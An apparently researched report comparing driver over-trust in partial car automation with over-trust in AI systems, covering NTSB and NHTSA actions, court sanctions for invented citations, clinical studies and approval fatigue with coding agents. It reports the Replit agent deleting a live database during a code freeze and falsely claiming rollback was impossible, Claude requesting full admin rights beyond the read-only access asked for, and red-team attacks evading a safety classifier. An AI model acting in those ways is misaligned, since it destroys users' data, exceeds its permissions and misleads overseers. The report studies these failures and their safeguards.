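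Ford had no Level 2 cars in 2017, so it never received H-17-41 or H-17-42. Its hands-free BlueCruise system still runs only on mapped highways and monitors the driver with a camera, and the NTSB credited Ford with safeguards that addressed what it had asked of other companies. The NTSB's grades cover only companies that received a letter, so we can't tell from them whether Ford was following the NTSB's advice or had its own reasons.

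### NHTSA's reasons for declining

NHTSA (2020) set out its objections in a letter of 22 June 2020. H-17-38 had asked it to develop a method of verifying that Level 2 systems run only in the conditions they were designed for. The agency called this "complex, resource-intensive, potentially impractical" and unlikely to change the available technology. It gave several reasons:

- The conditions have many dimensions, including speed, road type, weather, lighting and traffic.
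- Systems differ widely between manufacturers, and software updates can change them after sale.
- Federal standards must be objective and practicable, and manufacturers certify their own compliance. NHTSA thought that a single standard covering every system and condition might be impossible to write.
- A car whose automation works only on mapped roads is hard to test on a closed track.
- Level 2 systems rely on an attentive driver to manage the conditions, and the agency could still act against any defect that posed an unreasonable risk.

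The legal concern is serious, because a regulator that writes a vague standard may lose in court, a risk the NTSB does not face. But NHTSA addressed a harder problem than the recommendation posed. H-17-38 called for checking whether a car has safeguards that limit the system's use, not for testing how well each system performs in rain, glare or heavy traffic. NHTSA could have begun with road type alone. A carmaker could also supply a test mode for systems that work only on mapped roads.

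NHTSA went further where it had a measurable test. In 2015 the NTSB asked it to test collision-avoidance systems at high speeds (recommendation H-15-4). NHTSA was still exploring such tests in 2020, but its 2024 standard on emergency braking covers conditions like those of both BlueCruise crashes, according to the NTSB. Most cars must comply by September 2029, 14 years after the request. Congress had ordered a braking rule in 2021, so the standard is only partly a result of the NTSB's recommendation.

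NHTSA also declined H-20-2, which asked it to evaluate Autopilot for defects. It wrote that a Level 2 system was meant to assist drivers, not to relieve them of responsibility or stop them from breaking the law. It had not found that a defect investigation was warranted, and it asked the NTSB to close the recommendation as "reconsidered". Three months earlier, NHTSA (2020) had been similarly reluctant about the recommendations that followed the Uber crash, saying it would re-examine mandatory safety assessments for test vehicles when there was "greater understanding and consensus".

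NHTSA had investigated Autopilot once before, in PE16-007. It closed that investigation without identifying a trend that pointed to a safety defect, but said it was not concluding that no defect existed. To seek a recall, NHTSA would probably have needed evidence from many more crashes than the NTSB needs to make a recommendation.

### The Autopilot investigation and recall

Fourteen months after declining H-20-2, NHTSA opened a defect investigation, PE21-020, because Teslas using Autopilot or its cruise control had hit parked police and fire vehicles in 12 crashes. At least 17 people were hurt and one died. The investigation at first covered 765,000 cars.

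In September 2021, Tesla sent some cars a software update to help them detect emergency lights in the dark. On 12 October, NHTSA (2021) wrote to Tesla about the update and pointed out that a manufacturer must notify the agency and begin a recall once it determines that its vehicles contain a safety defect. Unlike an NTSB recommendation, this duty is binding, but only once the manufacturer or NHTSA has determined that a defect exists.

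NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, in June 2022. Its closing summary, NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), covers 956 crashes reported up to 30 August 2023. The agency set aside 489 of them because it had too little data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash had nothing to do with the investigation. It sorted the other 467 as follows:

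| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to avoid or hit less hard | 211 |
| The car left the road after the driver switched off the automatic steering by accident | 111 |
| The car left the road where grip was poor, for instance in the wet | 145 |

Only the first group matches the pattern of the BlueCruise crashes. The second is closer to the mode confusion on the Royal Majesty, because a driver who does not know that the steering is off cannot be expected to take over. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part.

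NHTSA concluded that Autopilot combined strong control of the car with weak checks on the driver. It said a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do had led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". In 2020 the agency had stressed that drivers were responsible for staying engaged, but it now wrote that manufacturers should design Level 2 systems to help them do so. It now agreed with much of what the NTSB had argued since Williston.

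Better data probably helped change NHTSA's view. It learned of 421 of the 467 crashes through media reports or its 2021 crash-reporting order, while only 12 appeared in owner complaints. The order partly met the NTSB's 2017 recommendation on crash reporting. The NTSB graded that recommendation as a failure, but the recommendation may have done more to bring about the recall than H-20-2 did.

Tesla filed recall 23V-838, covering 2,031,220 cars, on 12 December 2023, more than two years into the investigation. Tesla said the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, and its remedy was a software update to make warnings more effective and reduce mode confusion. As NHTSA describes it, the update includes no general limit on the roads where Autopilot runs, so it did more to address H-17-42 than H-17-41. Mueller and colleagues followed Tesla drivers for a month and found that they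 had learned to fit other activities around the car's reminders, which is a reason to doubt that stronger warnings would be enough.

NHTSA also had doubts about the remedy. When it closed its investigation EA22-002 on 25 April 2024, it opened a recall query, RQ24-009, to assess whether the remedy worked. No result of that query is known.

### BlueCruise and Full Self-Driving

On the same day, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of BlueCruise because of the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes. The latest known step came in January 2025, when NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA25-001, covering an estimated 129,222 Mustang Mach-Es from model years 2021 to 2024.

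NHTSA's opening summary, *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), reports that Ford programmed its adaptive cruise control not to respond to stationary objects when the car approaches them at 62 mph or more, because the sensors may falsely detect such objects at long distances. In both crashes the Ford was travelling at over 70 mph, so the cruise control would not have slowed for the stopped cars even if the sensors had detected them in time. Emergency braking, a separate function, did not activate either.

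Ford had a reasonable motive, since braking hard for no reason on a highway can also cause a crash. But many drivers would be surprised to learn that a hands-free highway system ignores a stopped car at ordinary highway speeds. NHTSA searched its own records and Ford's and found 32 crashes and 2,004 other reports involving BlueCruise and related Ford systems. In some of the reports, owners complained that the cruise control had unexpectedly failed to slow for a stopped or slow vehicle, forcing them to brake hard. The agency said it would study whether drivers could respond when a situation exceeded the system's limits.

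The NTSB's H-26-6 would not remove this limitation, because a car that keeps to a 70 mph speed limit is still above the threshold. H-26-1 might remove it, if the Department of Transportation issued guidelines that tied a system's top speed to what its sensors can handle.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving is the subject of two further NHTSA investigations. One began after four crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. NHTSA had rejected H-17-38 partly because it expected drivers to manage the conditions, but in its letter to Tesla it wrote that the driver "may not be aware" of being responsible for choosing the operating domain. NHTSA escalated this investigation, which covers 3.2 million cars, in March 2026. It opened the other in October 2025, after more than 50 reports of traffic violations by cars using the system. That investigation mainly concerns what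 the software does, so better supervision by drivers would address only part of the problem.

### The crash in Katy, Texas

On 19 June 2026 in Katy, Texas, a Tesla Model 3 went straight through a junction where the road ended and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that he had the self-driving software on, and local authorities at first reported that a driver-assistance system had been engaged, but NTSB investigators confirmed that he had overridden the software, according to Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*. The crash may therefore not be a case of a driver trusting the car too much.

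NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), its preliminary findings of 15 July, reported from the car's data that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was doing more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) said the findings suggested that the software was not to blame. Tesla had made the same claim about the accelerator within days of the crash. Covering Katy reported that prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July.

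The data show that the driver floored the accelerator. Overreliance in the usual sense, where a driver leaves the driving to the car, is a poor explanation for that. However, the NTSB has not determined the cause, and the preliminary findings do not explain why he pressed the pedal. He may have mistaken it for the brake or misunderstood what the car was doing. If he misunderstood the car, the automation could still be a factor.

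Crash counts need the same caution. NHTSA's reporting order covers crashes in which the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a crash can count even if the driver had already overridden the system. In EA22-002, investigators excluded about half of the reported crashes after examining them. Emirates 24|7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home* reported that since 2016 NHTSA had opened nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes in which it suspected that driver assistance was in use, and that about two dozen people had died in those crashes. Because these are suspected cases, the figures don't show how many drivers relied too much on their cars.

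### European rules and consumer ratings

The European Union has gone further, requiring systems that warn distracted drivers in new car models since 2024 and in all new vehicles since July 2026. The systems must monitor the driver's gaze whether or not partial automation is on. This requirement largely avoids NHTSA's difficulty with H-17-38, because a test of whether the car detects a driver looking away does not depend on the automation's operating domain.

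UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, deals with Level 2 systems more directly. It sets conditions for approving "driver control assistance systems" and requires them to check that the driver remains engaged. Countries that apply UN vehicle regulations approve a model before it goes on sale, while American manufacturers certify their own cars, so the regulation has no direct force in the United States. But it shows that regulators can write requirements for these systems, at least where an approval authority can examine each design.

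Safety ratings influence manufacturers through their reputations. Euro NCAP, the European new-car assessment programme, gives its top safety ratings only to cars with eye-tracking monitors. Its protocol calls for an alert after the driver looks away for 3 seconds, compared with 5 in the Fords. It also counts repeated glances away from the road, and the count resets only when the driver looks back at the road for 2 seconds. None of the San Antonio driver's last looks at the road lasted longer than 0.4 seconds, too short to reset the count.

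In the United States, Consumer Reports began rating Level 2 systems in 2023 and IIHS followed in 2024. The IIHS tests include attaching a weight to the steering wheel to see whether it fools the sensor. Both organisations rated BlueCruise well compared with its competitors, but the two crashes exposed gaps in its monitoring. Their ratings of some cars also differed. Ratings can push companies towards better designs, but a good rating does not prove that the monitoring works.

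In 2022, NHTSA put driver monitoring on a list of emerging technologies to consider over the next five to ten years for its rating scheme, the New Car Assessment Program. The NTSB replied that such systems "are far from novel technologies" and that other organisations already rated them.

### The courts and the name "Autopilot"

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida (*Benavides v. Tesla*). A Model S on Autopilot had run through a junction and killed a young woman standing beside a parked car. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

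The driver in that case had bent down to look for a dropped phone while his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. Tesla argued that this made him solely responsible. He testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to brake. A driver can therefore override the system and still trust it too much, so the Katy investigators will need to know what the driver in their case believed the car would do, as well as which pedals he pressed.

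A verdict this large gives a manufacturer a financial reason to change its design, unlike an NTSB grade. But a jury decides a case about one crash, years after it happened, and does not tell the company what a safe design would be. An appeal can delay the effect further.

California's regulators argued that the name "Autopilot" could mislead customers about what the system does. Tesla dropped the name in 2026 because of the dispute, according to RTTNews. The change removes one misleading cue, though none of the NTSB's main recommendations had asked for it.

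### Late 2026

The NTSB sent recommendations H-26-1 to H-26-6 on 14 April 2026, so the 90 days it allows for replies ended on 13 July. No reply from Ford, NHTSA or the Department of Transportation is publicly known. NHTSA had already done some work relevant to H-26-4, and presented early results of its research on driver monitoring in November 2025.

Tesla's safeguards now include a cabin camera as well as the steering-wheel sensor, but videos posted online raise doubts about how well they work. An NBC News report found 43 videos of people apparently asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. In September 2026 Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, wrote to the Secretary of Transportation about the report. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reported that he wanted NHTSA to make sure manufacturers had adequate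 safeguards against foreseeable misuse.

The videos cannot show how often drivers fall asleep in moving Teslas. People post striking footage, some drivers may be pretending, and an increase in videos could reflect more cars or more attention online. But if even a few of the videos are genuine, a driver can sleep in a moving Tesla long enough to be filmed, and preventing that is close to the least a monitoring system should do.

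Krishnamoorthi also asked whether NHTSA had evaluated the safeguards when something blocks the camera, visibility is poor, or drivers wear sunglasses or hats to defeat the camera. Tesla, NHTSA and the department did not immediately comment. A published result from RQ24-009 might have answered part of his question for the cars in the 2023 recall.

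## Over-trust in deployed AI systems: incidents and measurements

Lawyers, doctors and programmers who use AI systems sometimes accept output they should have checked. In one 2026 experiment, 86% of paid testers supervising an AI coding agent approved a plainly dangerous command. Drivers of partially automated cars behave similarly. Over-trust explains only some of the AI cases, because some users were short of time, one had an agent that broke its instructions, and others had good reason to expect correct output.

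The assistants and agents discussed here mostly run on large language models, which write text by predicting what is likely to come next. Assistants answer questions or draft documents, while agents also take actions with software tools, such as running commands on the user's computer. Users supervise these systems much as a driver supervises a partially automated car, but they usually have more time to catch errors. A driver may have only seconds to react to a stopped car, whereas a lawyer can check a citation from an assistant at any time before the deadline.

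### Invented citations in court

Language models sometimes invent court decisions, or quotations from real ones, that look genuine. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, a federal appeals court opinion, Elrod (2026) traced the first high-profile incident in the federal courts to 2023, when a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* cited seven cases that did not exist. She wrote that the errors are now often false quotations from real cases, which are harder to recognise.

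*Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina, describes one such failure in unusual detail. Rudy Renfer, a government lawyer with a 30-year career, was defending a change to the military health programme's drug coverage. His brief attributed quotations to appeals court decisions that did not contain them, and the plaintiff noticed. Renfer first told the court he had filed an unfinished draft by mistake, and did not mention AI. Under oath in March 2026, he said he had accidentally saved another document over his draft, "panicked" and used AI to catch up. He had not verified the quotations, although he "could have sworn" he had edited the brief.

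The court found that he had knowingly filed a brief containing false material. It limited the sanction to a public reprimand because his career had already suffered. According to news reports that the court cited, the Justice Department fired him the day after the hearing.

If Renfer's testimony is accurate, this was overreliance without much over-trust. He meant to check the quotations, so he presumably knew they might be wrong, but he mistakenly thought he had already checked them. However, the court did not accept that his conduct was unintentional. The only direct evidence of what he believed is his own word, and lawyers facing sanctions have a motive to describe a lapse as an accident.

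Over-trust is easier to see in *Brooks v. Lowe's*, a personal injury case in Louisiana. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) quotes the judge's order. The plaintiff's lawyer used Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, to draft a brief, and a law clerk found invented quotations in it. When the lawyer told Claude to correct them, it produced more false material, which he filed without review. He had believed the output was accurate, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). That belief is hard to defend, since he had just learned that the tool had failed at the same task. The judge fined him $1,000.

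Some lawyers arranged checks that were not independent. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case in which 14 of the 60 cases in a lawyer's brief did not exist. He had run the brief through three rounds of AI review without checking the citations himself. The Royal Majesty's position alarm had a similar weakness. A quick independent check of five cases chosen at random would have given the lawyer about a 75% chance of finding at least one that did not exist. His client lost the case by default as a sanction.

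Users of AI can also be wrong about what their colleagues will check. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes an Illinois lawyer who used ChatGPT for a brief that cited a nonexistent case. She said she knew that AI could hallucinate, or make things up, but not that it could invent case law. She also knew that other partners would review the brief. They did, but lead counsel did not consider checking the cases part of his final review. The court fined the firm $50,000 and the lawyer $10,000.

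A lawyer told a California judge that he had used Claude to draft a motion because of "tight time constraints", according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026). The motion contained invented quotations.

Courts have little need to separate these causes. In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit appeals court penalised two lawyers for briefs that cited nonexistent cases and for their lack of candour about them. Hoodline (2026) quotes the judges' warning about "the risks of overreliance on generative AI". The NTSB also used the word "overreliance", but the judges were deciding whether to punish someone. The judge in Renfer's case wrote that a lawyer is responsible for the authorities he presents "regardless of how they came to appear in the brief", whereas an accident investigator would have begun by asking how they got there.

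### Counting the court cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented AI content. It also includes some unconfirmed allegations. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the database listed 2,184 cases on 12 October 2026, of which 1,492 were American. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587. The number involving American lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by mid-October.

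UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found 889 decisions with a warning about suspect citations on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw, two commercial research services, in early June. Charlotin's list had 1,058 American cases at the time. The three lists probably overlap heavily, and their roughly similar sizes suggest that Charlotin's total does not depend much on his personal judgement about what to include.

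The rise may have stopped for now. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reported that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Lawyers may be checking more carefully, or newer models may hallucinate less. The latest figures could also be incomplete if decisions take months to reach the people who compile them.

None of these lists measures over-trust. An entry looks the same whether the lawyer was in a hurry or thought the tool never errs. It may also record only a warning from the court rather than a sanction. The British list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), mixes suspected cases with confirmed ones. Still, the court records show that many people, including experienced professionals, file AI-written text without checking it.

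### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Medical researchers can measure over-trust by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice and seeing who follows it. The clearest estimate comes from a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

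| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The gaps in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions overstate the harm, because part of each gap comes from right suggestions helping the radiologists. The radiologists also knew they were in a study, and a product that was wrong in 30% of cases would probably soon lose their trust.

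*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below baseline. The review also cites evidence that people defer more to an AI system as its output becomes harder to verify.

Similar evidence exists for language models. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced physicians, but not specialists, diagnose rare blood diseases. Much of that benefit disappeared when the model's answers were biased, and having the model reason at greater length did not restore it.

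Explaining an AI system's advice does not reliably protect users when the advice is wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the recommendations did not eliminate the effect. The information given in Volvo's class did not reliably protect drivers either.

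The harm looks much smaller when the system is seldom wrong. In a crossover trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 assessments with AI assistance, and the AI was wrong in 120 of them. Pathologists lost accuracy by adopting the AI's error in 12 assessments, which is 0.2% of the total and about one in ten of those where the AI was wrong. They improved with the AI's help more often than they got worse.

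This result is compatible with the mammogram study. Total harm depends on how often the system is wrong and how often people follow its errors, and the mammogram study used an artificially high error rate. But people may notice a smaller share of the errors when a system is reliable, as in Parasuraman and colleagues' flight simulations.

There is less evidence from ordinary clinics, but it is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which a chatbot prepared patients' cases before they saw a specialist. The researchers tried to distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not, and did little better than chance. The physicians therefore probably did not copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but this test would not have detected a physician who followed an occasional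 wrong suggestion.

Doctors can also rely on a system too little. *AI Consilium* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to the language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In a second trial, GPT-4 improved physicians' scores on patient-care tasks, but they took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. If the physicians were ignoring good advice, this would be an example of what Parasuraman and Riley call disuse. However, the exploratory result for GPT-4 alone came from a test with written cases, which are tidier than the cases doctors see in practice.

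### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was building software with an AI agent from Replit when the agent deleted his live production database. He wrote in a post reproduced by The Stack that this happened "during a code freeze", when nobody is supposed to change the code.

The agent also told him that he could not restore the database, but he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduced, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Fortune (2025) reported that he had recovered the data manually.

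Tom's Hardware quoted the agent's explanation, which included the statements that it had violated explicit instructions and "panicked instead of thinking". This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model will produce a plausible explanation when asked for one, and the agent's statement about the rollback was false. Renfer also said that he had panicked, but he was describing something he could remember.

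Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. He announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better ways to restore data, and a mode for planning with the agent without risking code. According to NDTV, he also promised Lemkin a refund and said the company would conduct a postmortem.

Both men's accounts point mainly to a system failure. The agent did what Lemkin had told it not to do, and Replit's design gave it access to live data during development work. Lemkin was still watching the agent, and if he over-trusted anything, it was the ability of an instruction to stop it. A code freeze of this kind is a request, whereas a system-based safeguard would have blocked the agent from the database whatever it had read in the conversation. He seems to have recognised this afterwards, writing that the first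 rule his chief technology officer had taught him was never to touch the production database.

### How often users approve an agent's actions

Many coding agents ask for permission before they act, which should give the user a chance to prevent such an accident. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did this by default until August 2026. But a user can approve a command with one click without reading it, much as a Tesla driver could satisfy Autopilot's sensor by nudging the wheel. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

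Users also turn the prompts off more often as they gain experience. According to jc-aiwiki's notes on a study Anthropic published in February 2026, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval about 20% of the time, while those with 750 or more did so over 40% of the time.

This resembles the way drivers grew more disengaged over a month with Pilot Assist, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Many had perhaps stopped approving each step and instead watched for signs of trouble, which can be a better use of attention. They might also have given the agent harder tasks or let it run for longer, which would have given them more reason to interrupt.

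Anthropic interpreted the gradual change as a steady growth in trust, but acknowledged that some users might have been adjusting the product to their preferences (study text republished by The Greek Courier, 2026). A selection effect may also have contributed. People whom the agent served badly probably gave up before their 750th session, so the experienced group would contain more people with good reason to trust it.

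Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accepted 97% of approval prompts and that 25% of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips these prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some commands in advance.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence of over-trust, because most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they do not approve everything, but a plan gives them more to disagree with than a routine command does.

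A better test uses a command that people clearly should reject. Anthropic ran one with 1,053 paid testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study and did not know which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

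The decline during a session fits the vigilance research that Bainbridge cited, and poor interface design probably contributes. Each prompt interrupts the user's work, a user may see hundreds in a day, and a dangerous prompt looks the same as a harmless one. The testers who had seen more than 50 prompts may also have clicked fastest from the start, which would make the decline look steeper than it was for any one person.

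These results may not carry over to programmers working on their own projects. The testers had less reason to read carefully, because mistakes in the test environment had no consequences for them. Anthropic also published the figures while replacing most approval prompts with an automated check, so it was arguing for a change to its own product. Even so, the refusal rate was only 13.6%, so real users could refuse several times as often and still approve many dangerous commands.

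### Over-trust and rational delegation

People who skip a check are not necessarily making a mistake. Nobody verifies every sum that a calculator produces. Whether a check is worth making depends on four quantities: the probability *p* that the output is wrong, the probability *d* that the check would catch the error, the loss *L* that the error would cause and the cost *c* of checking. The check pays for itself if

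*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose one command in 1,000 would do $1,000 of damage, and a programmer who earns $60 an hour spends six seconds, or 10 cents' worth of time, checking each one. If checking always caught the dangerous command, each check would save $1 on average. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, a check saves about 14 cents. At the 5% rate seen late in a session, it saves 5 cents, which is less than it costs. A tired programmer who stops reading prompts may therefore be acting sensibly. Reading each command slowly would catch more of the dangerous ones, but it would also cost more.

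Delegation is rational when the user's estimates of these quantities are about right and checking would not be worthwhile. When a user over-trusts the system, its probability of failure, *p*, is higher than they think. The user's behaviour looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing how often the system fails and what the user had reason to believe about it.

The lawyer in *Brooks* clearly fails this test. He knew that Claude had already invented quotations in the brief, he could easily have looked up the new ones, and a false one could damage his client's case. Renfer's deadline made checking harder, but not enough to justify filing unread quotations under his own name.

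It is less clear whether the radiologists over-trusted the system. Ten correct suggestions in a row gave them some reason to trust it, although a system that was wrong one time in five would still get ten in a row right about 11% of the time. Inexperienced radiologists may have followed wrong suggestions more often because they doubted their own judgement and thought the system was more likely to be right. The finding that people defer more when an output is hard to verify has a similar possible explanation, but over-trust would also produce both patterns.

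A choice that makes sense for the user can still be wrong because someone else bears the loss. By Vaquill's count, the median penalty is $3,000 among the American lawyer cases that list a dollar figure. A busy lawyer might decide that an occasional fine costs less than checking every citation. But the client may lose the case, and the opponent and the court have to spend time looking for decisions that do not exist. Likewise, none of the three people who died in the BlueCruise crashes was in the Fords using the system.

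### Errors without a count of uses

NHTSA's crash reports lack the mileage data needed to calculate a crash rate, and usage data for AI systems are even scarcer. Nobody knows how many court filings lawyers have written with AI and checked properly, or how many contain errors that went unnoticed. The steep rise in cases involving American lawyers in 2025 could therefore mean that lawyers became more careless, that many more of them used AI, or that judges and opponents got better at spotting invented material. Similarly, the Replit deletion shows that such a failure can happen, but outsiders do not know how many times agents have worked near live data without harm.

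The medical trials report how many assessments clinicians made, so they provide error rates, but each rate applies to one trial with one system. Anthropic also has the totals for its product, but its August announcement gave the approval data as percentages, which other researchers cannot check without access to the sessions.

Errors are also easier to miss than crashes, which leave damaged cars and often a police report. An invented quotation comes to light only if someone looks it up. UNC Law Library points out that published decisions cover only people who were caught and whose cases the court wrote about. The Bloomberg Government opinion article *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* complains that there is no coordinated collection of data on AI-related sanctions and calls on Congress to require it.

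The court records also often omit the product. NHTSA can sort crash reports by manufacturer, but only 117 of the 587 American lawyer entries in Charlotin's database name the AI tool. ChatGPT is named most often, which may reflect how many people use it. Products sold specifically to lawyers also appear, and a 2025 study cited by UNC Law Library found that leading legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Without knowing how often lawyers use each product, nobody can tell from the database which they over-trust most.

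## Applying the recommendations to deployed AI systems

Most of the transport recommendations have a workable equivalent for AI agents, and some companies already follow several of them. Unlike measures that rely on an attentive reviewer, enforced limits and recoverable data protect users who are not paying attention, so they carry over best. No body like the NTSB investigates failures of AI products or follows up on advice about them, although members of Congress have proposed two boards for cyber incidents.

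### Limits on what an agent can reach

A notice telling users to check an agent's work is much like a warning in a car's manual. In recommendation H-17-41, the NTSB asked carmakers to build in limits that the car itself enforces. The equivalent for an agent would be limits on its tasks, tools, data and permissions. The agent's maker would have to build these limits and choose safe defaults. Customers would have to adjust them, because the maker does not know which of their databases matter most.

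The most dependable way to limit an agent is to withhold access. An agent without write access to a live database cannot delete it, even if it misreads an instruction. In Claude Code's auto mode, the default for many users since August 2026, Anthropic relies on a less certain method, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) that blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. For example, when someone at Anthropic asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and the classifier stopped it.

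Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into coding sessions, and the classifier missed 12% of them. After Anthropic improved the classifier, the miss rate fell to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating this as the rate in ordinary work, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

Users can also get around limits that annoy them. Auto mode never approves some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, but a user can leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Before auto mode became the default, 62% of users had at some point skipped the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, is safer, but Anthropic calls it "high-maintenance" because each new capability must be configured. Administrators can lock the permission mode for a whole company,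 which may matter as much as the limits themselves.

A bill in Congress would apply similar measures to the government's own AI agents. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the AI INSIGHT Act would help federal agencies keep track of their agents, limit what each can access and turn any of them off.

An assistant that only writes text has fewer functions to restrict. A legal drafting tool could block the export of a brief until software had found every cited case in a legal database. That would have stopped the citations of nonexistent cases. To catch Renfer's false quotations from real decisions, the software would also have had to compare the quotations with the text of the decisions.

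### Protections that stay on with the agent

In recommendation H-26-6, the NTSB asked Ford to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running. For an AI agent, the comparable protections are backups, reversible actions and test systems kept separate from live ones. These should be in place before the agent starts, and the agent should not be able to turn them off.

Replit now does some of this. According to a company spokesperson quoted in the AI Incident Database, developers used to have to separate the two databases themselves, but Replit now does it automatically, and the agent "cannot modify production data under any circumstance". This is a strong claim from a company with an interest in making it. In its documentation, Replit also tells customers to check that their app has no other database connection, so an app that uses an outside database may not have the same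 protection.

The case for separation is based on how it works rather than on accident counts. Separation also reduces the need for approval prompts, because a good backup lowers the loss that a check could prevent. If one command in 1,000 is harmful and a backup cuts the loss from $1,000 to $50, even a perfect check saves an average of only 5 cents per command and costs 10 cents of a programmer's time.

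Backups cannot undo a leaked password, a sent email or a payment. Anthropic's scale of harm reflects this, with reversible changes to a local file at 0, deleted rows in a live database at 7 and a leak of a company's entire source code at 10. Developers could let agents take reversible actions freely and block the rest or require human review. Auto mode partly does this, for instance by checking what unsaved work a command would discard before allowing it.

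### Fewer prompts, and tests of whether anyone reads them

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is the best available evidence on approval prompts, and its results are discouraging for human review. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%), while the testers refused 143. The classifier would have allowed only six of those 143, so requiring a tester's approval as well would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the two checks tended to fail on the same commands.

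The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it does not show how often the classifier blocks harmless ones. Too many false alarms may lead people to switch the system off. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and a model graded the harm, so the difference may not be due to auto mode.

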